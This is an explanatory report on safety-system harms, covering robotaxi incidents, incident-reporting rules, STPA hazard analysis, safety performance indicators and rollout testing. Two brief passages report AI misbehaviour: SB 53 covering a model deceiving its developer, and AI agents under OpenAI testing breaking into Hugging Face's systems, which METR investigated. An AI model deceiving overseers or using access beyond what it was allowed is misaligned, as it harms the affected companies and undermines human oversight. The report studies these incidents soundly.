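Waymo said that the work zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets and will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban puts the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas after the school bus recall the cars kept driving near buses while investigators tried to find out whether the update had worked.

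### What Cruise left out

An investigation can go wrong from the start if a company leaves out the most important fact. On October 3, 2023, the day after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise staff met with NHTSA, the California DMV and other officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff planned to let the officials see it in the video, but connection problems interfered with some of the showings, and the staff did not mention it aloud.

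The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. But Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company paid three penalties in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information about the crash.
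- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also agreed to closer supervision for at least two years.
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

The total of about $2.1 million is much less than Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian. Losing its state permits probably hurt the company far more.

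With the dragging left out, the incident looked like a crash that another driver had started and the robotaxi had braked for. Investigators who believed this would have asked whether the car could have braked sooner. They would have had no reason to examine the software that controls the car after a collision, which was later recalled.

Waymo at first refused to say how many of its cars had stalled in the San Francisco blackout, which had a similar effect. The total it later released was about 38 times the number of incidents in the city's records. That total included some ordinary traffic delays, but anyone using only the city's records to plan for the next power cut would have greatly underestimated the problem.

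### Which incidents companies must report

Investigators usually need someone to tell them about an incident. Reporting rules cover some kinds of harm and leave out others:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Examples outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in 2025 | A crash within 30 seconds of automated driving | Near misses, traffic violations and blocked ambulances |
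| California's vehicle rules | A collision, a police notice of a traffic violation, some system failures, or a stuck car | Near misses and violations that no officer sees |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system | Minor injuries, and harm from most cars and aircraft |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with one of the largest AI models | Needless refusals and wrongful flags |

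The federal order gives the company five days to report a driverless crash if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nobody but its braking or steering allegedly contributed.

Waymo had to report the January 2026 crash in which one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, but it does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA is also investigating what the car in Santa Monica did after the impact. To learn about the school bus cases, the agency had to send Waymo a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks for video of each incident, any exchange with remote assistance and the company's explanation of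 the software's decisions. A company that does not answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

California requires a report within 10 days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The state's 2026 regulations add regular reports on system failures and immobilised vehicles. These would include a robotaxi stuck in an intersection, but might not record that it held up an ambulance.

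Article 73 of the EU AI Act is broader in some ways because it does not require a crash. Developers of high-risk systems must report deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

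But the AI Act leaves most cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, and an object detector like the one at Kenwood High School does not seem to be on its list of high-risk uses. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). Companies are unlikely to file many reports under Article 73 before those dates.

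California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include catastrophes, injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may not meet any of these conditions.

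Outsiders sometimes investigate AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Unlike the US National Transportation Safety Board, METR cannot compel a company to hand over records, so the quality of such an inquiry depends on what the company will share.

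### Hindsight, selection and missing denominators

People who know how an event ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told an outcome rated it as more likely than those he told nothing, even when he asked them to ignore it.

An investigator who has seen the stop arms in the bus video may likewise find the remote worker's "No" inexplicable. The investigator can then blame the worker and stop too early, leaving the next worker with the same picture and the same question. Asking other workers to judge the footage without telling them the outcome partly guards against this. Some criticism is still fair, though. By November 2025, Waymo had 19 reports from one school district, so it could have foreseen another violation without hindsight.

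Investigations also draw on an unrepresentative sample of events. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, and a district without them might have just as many violations but no evidence of them. The complaints that lead to an investigation can also push designers in one direction, towards software that moves out of the way if robotaxis have been blocking buses, or software that stays still if they have been passing school buses. Fixing only the problem under investigation can make the other worse unless someone measures both.

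Incident reports are least useful for working out how often something goes wrong, because they leave out the times when it went right. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it was "confident" they did better than human drivers. He said human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

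Over 36 school weeks, 10,000 violations is about 280 a week, or roughly 185 times Waymo's 1.5, but there are also far more human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 0.5 percent of vehicle encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. A small fleet could easily fall below that share. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither the agency nor the company appears to have published the answer.

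## Measures and analyses that count the harm

Investigators count a safety system's harms after they occur. Designers can find some of them earlier, but only if the metric they minimize includes the harm the system causes.

### Total harm

Suppose a system meets *N* hazards and detects a share *s* of them. It also makes *F* false activations. Let *m* be the average harm from a missed hazard, *k* the harm from a correct intervention, and *a* the harm from a false activation. Then:

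total harm = *N*(1 − *s*) × *m* + *N* × *s* × *k* + *F* × *a*

In an invented example, a system meets 100 hazards and detects 90 percent of them. Each miss does a harm of 1, each correct intervention 0.02, and each of 1,000 false activations 0.005. Its designers could raise detection to 95 percent, but this would triple the false activations:

| Source of harm | Original design | More sensitive design |
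|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Correct interventions | 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 | 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 |
| False activations | 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 | 3,000 × 0.005 = 15 |
| Total | 16.8 | 21.9 |

Either design is far better than no system, which would leave a total of 100. But a team that judged them by detection alone would choose the more harmful one.

Each extra detection prevents 0.98 units of harm, so five of them offset the harm from 980 false activations. The more sensitive design would therefore do less harm than the other if it made fewer than 1,980 false activations, or if each one caused less than about 0.0025 units of harm, half the assumed figure. The choice between the designs depends on the harm per false activation, which designers seldom measure and NHTSA's false-activation tests for brakes do not measure.

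The terms also affect each other when a person has to act on an alert. If users who get three times as many false alerts start to ignore one true alert in ten, they will act on only 85.5 percent of hazards, fewer than with the original design.

### Unlike harms on one scale

Adding harms together requires a common unit, which governments already have for physical injuries. The US Department of Transportation counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death and a serious one as 0.105, so about 330 minor injuries count as much as one death. Economists also put a price on delay. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

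Some conversions need more information. To convert ambulance delays, an analyst needs to know what kinds of calls the ambulances were answering, because a ten-minute delay could kill a patient in cardiac arrest but make almost no difference to one with a sprained ankle. Other harms have no accepted conversion. For example, there is no agreed figure for how many minor injuries equal handcuffing a 16-year-old at gunpoint over a bag of crisps.

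A total also does not show who bears the harm, which is one reason Koopman and Widen want separate limits on risk transfer for robotaxis. Their paper "Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety", in a journal from SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, considers the legal and ethical objections to a single net figure.

It seems best to add up injuries and delays, and to list harms such as wrongful arrest separately. People can compare two designs without agreeing on exactly how much worse one harm is than another. For example, a lower threshold on a gun detector might find one more gun but send armed police to 400 more innocent students. To choose between the thresholds, people need only decide whether one such encounter is more or less than 1/400 as bad as missing a gun.

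### An STPA of "pull over after a collision"

The total-harm formula covers only harms that somebody has thought of. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, gives designers a systematic way to look for more. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, map who or what controls the system, and examine each command for ways it could be unsafe (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). They then work out what could cause each unsafe command.

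For a robotaxi that has just had a collision, the losses are injuries and delays to other people, such as patients waiting for an ambulance. The relevant hazards are:

- H1: The car moves while a person is under it or in its path.
- H2: The car is standing where another vehicle may hit it.
- H3: The car is blocking traffic or an emergency vehicle.

The driving software controls the car and receives readings from its cameras, lidars and wheels. A remote worker can also approve or forbid a movement. The command "pull over" can be unsafe in all four of the ways that STPA considers, and turning each unsafe command around gives a design constraint:

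| Type | Unsafe control action | Design constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not order a pullover when the car is in a live lane and nobody is under it or in its path (H2, H3) | Once the software or a remote worker confirms that the way is clear, the car must leave the lane |
| Given in the wrong situation | The software orders a pullover while a person is under the car or in its path (H1) | The car must not move until a check shows that nobody is there, and must treat an unidentified object as a person |
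| Wrong time or order | The software orders a pullover before the check is complete (H1), or long after it (H2, H3) | The car must request help as soon as it stops, finish the check before moving, and then move within a set time |
| Wrong length | The car keeps moving after it meets unexpected resistance (H1), or stops halfway out of the lane (H2, H3) | The car must stop at once if resistance or wheel slip suggests contact, and otherwise continue until it is clear of the lane |

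Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe the actual situation first and leave the software's incorrect model of it for the next step. The table should therefore say "a person is under the car." That "the software recorded a side impact" is one possible cause, to be considered later. Other possible causes are that no sensor covers the space underneath, that a remote worker gives the wrong answer, or that the software classifies a slipping wheel as a broken sensor. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the constraint against moving is the same for all.

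A Cruise robotaxi broke that constraint in 2023. The case is weak evidence for STPA, because anyone who writes the table now already knows about the crash.

### The cost of staying in a live lane

The constraints conflict when the car cannot tell whether someone is underneath. Staying still avoids H1 but prolongs H2 and H3. STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not estimate how likely each hazard is, so designers need to weigh the harms separately.

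Suppose that when the software cannot rule out a person under the car, someone is there in 1 of every 200 cases, and moving the car would do them a harm of 1. The expected harm of moving immediately is then 0.005. Suppose also that on a slow city street, another vehicle hits a stationary car once every 2,000 minutes, with an average harm of 0.1. Waiting then adds an expected harm of 0.00005 a minute, so it is worthwhile if somebody can check under the car within 100 minutes. On a motorway, another vehicle might hit the car once every 100 minutes, with an average harm of 0.5. Waiting then adds 0.005 a minute, so the check has to take less than one minute.

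All these figures are invented, and they leave out blocked traffic. Counting a single delayed ambulance could shorten the 100 minutes considerably. But the calculation shows why one fixed rule for every road would be a poor choice. The company can also use it to set a target for its remote staff, since a car that may have to stop on a motorway needs someone who can look at its cameras within seconds. Hazard lights and an immediate call to the emergency services would reduce the harm from waiting on any road.

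### What STPA finds compared with older methods

Two of the main older methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts list how each part could fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything these methods found in every comparison, identified many more problems and took much less time. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) repeats a version of this claim, that STPA covers all the causes the older methods identify.

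At least one comparison contradicts this. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were the same, so STPA missed eight that FMEA found. STPA gave more detail about causes, especially communication errors. One person did each analysis, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the person.

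The FMEA table in that study names a collision with the vehicle in front as an effect of several failures but never names one with the vehicle behind, although some entries refer loosely to a "potential crash situation". Analysts using any method can overlook harm to people they have not listed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Three groups of seven took turns with the methods:

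| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA in 23 percent more time, so it was slightly more productive per minute. The shares are percentages of all the requirements that the students reported. They add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method found it. The shares do not measure how many of the real dangers any method caught.

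Other comparisons also favour STPA, though less strongly than its inventors do. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, which is close to the method Boeing used to rate MCAS. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) examined the four methods on automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them. Combining methods seems sensible given how little the two lists overlapped in Sulaman's study.

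The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found that STPA identified the most risks of three methods that examine whole systems. But its reliability (whether the same analyst gets the same result again) and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the methods did not differ significantly. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (2023), McCormack, Read and colleagues found that STPA came closest of four methods to a benchmark analysis, with one analyst for each method.

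Several analysts working separately may do better. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individuals did poorly but pooling their analyses significantly improved the results. Pooling takes a lot of work, however, because the number of items in an STPA can grow exponentially, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). A company could reserve the pooled approach for commands that move a vehicle or call the police.

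### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Under UL 4600, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its product is safe enough for a particular use and place. The company also decides what "safe" means, so it could omit a harm, although the standard contains long lists of things to consider. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the version of UL 4600 that went to a vote required figures for both missed objects and "ghost" objects that were not there, which a detection rate does not count.

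A safety case rests on assumptions that may turn out to be false once the product is in use. A safety performance indicator tests one of these assumptions using a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, a particular claim in the safety case is wrong. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, such as crashes, from leading indicators, which measure warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. The UL 4600 standard does not accept lagging indicators alone.

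Three possible indicators for a robotaxi company, with invented thresholds, are:

| Claim in the safety case | Numerator | Denominator | Trigger and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car moves after a collision only when nobody is under it or in its path | Cars that moved before completing the check | All collisions | One case: switch off automatic pullovers across the fleet |
| Remote staff answer before a waiting car causes an obstruction | Requests that waited over 30 seconds | All requests from cars in traffic lanes in the past 10 minutes | Over 2 percent: send no more cars into the area and call in more staff |
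| Cars brake hard needlessly at most once per 100,000 miles | Hard braking for which reviewers find no hazard | Each million miles | 18 or more cases: restrict speeds and investigate the software |

The claim allows 10 cases of needless braking per million miles, but the trigger is set at 18 because counts vary by chance. A fleet that averages 10 will have 11 or more in about 42 percent of million-mile periods, but 18 or more in only 1.4 percent. If the true rate doubles, the indicator has about a 70 percent chance of reaching 18 in the next million miles, which a fleet as busy as Waymo's was in late 2025 covers in half a week.

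If a car moves before checking, one case is enough to justify switching off the manoeuvre, because the harm can be severe and the company can do so without taking its cars off the road. Ratiu and colleagues list other responses, including lowering speeds, closing areas to the cars, changing the software and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

A claim can be false even when its indicator stays below its threshold. Reviewers may wrongly classify needless braking as justified, and a safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the company lacks a warning sign and should add one. Their paper is an early proposal and does not measure whether fleets with such indicators harm fewer people.

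### Learning before the harm is widespread

Developers have several ways to test a safety system's side effects before everyone depends on it:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the system makes decisions but does not act | False and missed activations in real conditions | Harm from the intervention, and people's responses to it |
| Staged release: a few users or places get the system first | Frequent harms and unexpected responses | Harms that are rare, or absent from the first places |
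| Randomised withholding: chance decides who gets the intervention | Whether people do better or worse overall | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
| Common-cause stress test: one simulated event affects many units | Overload and shared weaknesses | Events that nobody thought to simulate |

Silent running suits brakes and medical alerts because it puts nobody at extra risk from a false activation. A carmaker could run new braking software silently in cars people already drive, and record each time it would have braked when the driver safely carried on. The 150,000 miles needed to check for rare false braking would then be fairly cheap to collect. Dutta and colleagues used the same approach in hospitals when they hid sepsis scores from doctors. The ethical difficulty is that the system may correctly detect an emergency and warn nobody. A hospital should decide in advance whether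 researchers will intervene in such a case, even if doing so spoils some of the data.

Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a fault can reach. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update for its threat detector. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. The computers failed almost immediately, so releasing the update to a small group first would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such updates.

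A small rollout stage is much less likely to reveal rare harms than common ones. If one activation in 10,000 injures someone, a stage with 1,000 activations has only about a 10 percent chance of including an injury. About 30,000 activations are needed for a 95 percent chance. The first locations must also contain the relevant hazards. If a company releases robotaxi software to a few cars in July, those cars will encounter hardly any school buses. Pedestrians in the first city cannot opt out, so the company owes that city a clear rule for when it will stop the rollout.

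Randomised withholding gives the best evidence because it measures what happens to people, as the trials of defibrillator settings and kidney alerts did. It is ethical only when experts are unsure which option is better. A carmaker could randomly assign cars to two warning thresholds that both seem reasonable, but nobody should randomly disable a car's brakes when a pedestrian steps out. A trial needs about 7,700 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in harm from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Its monitors also need the authority to stop it early, as the monitors of Strom's trial did.

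The evidence for common-cause stress tests is mostly engineering experience. For more than a decade, Netflix has deliberately switched off its own servers to test whether its service keeps running. A robotaxi company can do most of this testing in simulation, with real remote staff answering simulated requests. Live tests on public roads could block the ambulances that the company wants to protect, so the company needs the emergency services to agree to them.

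The test's result depends heavily on the size of the simulated event. In the earlier example of 70 remote workers and 3,000 cars, the staff could not keep up with a power cut that affected 800 cars. A cut affecting 400 would produce about 123 requests a minute, which they could handle, so a company that tested only the smaller outage would conclude that it had enough staff. The test should also include calls from emergency dispatchers.
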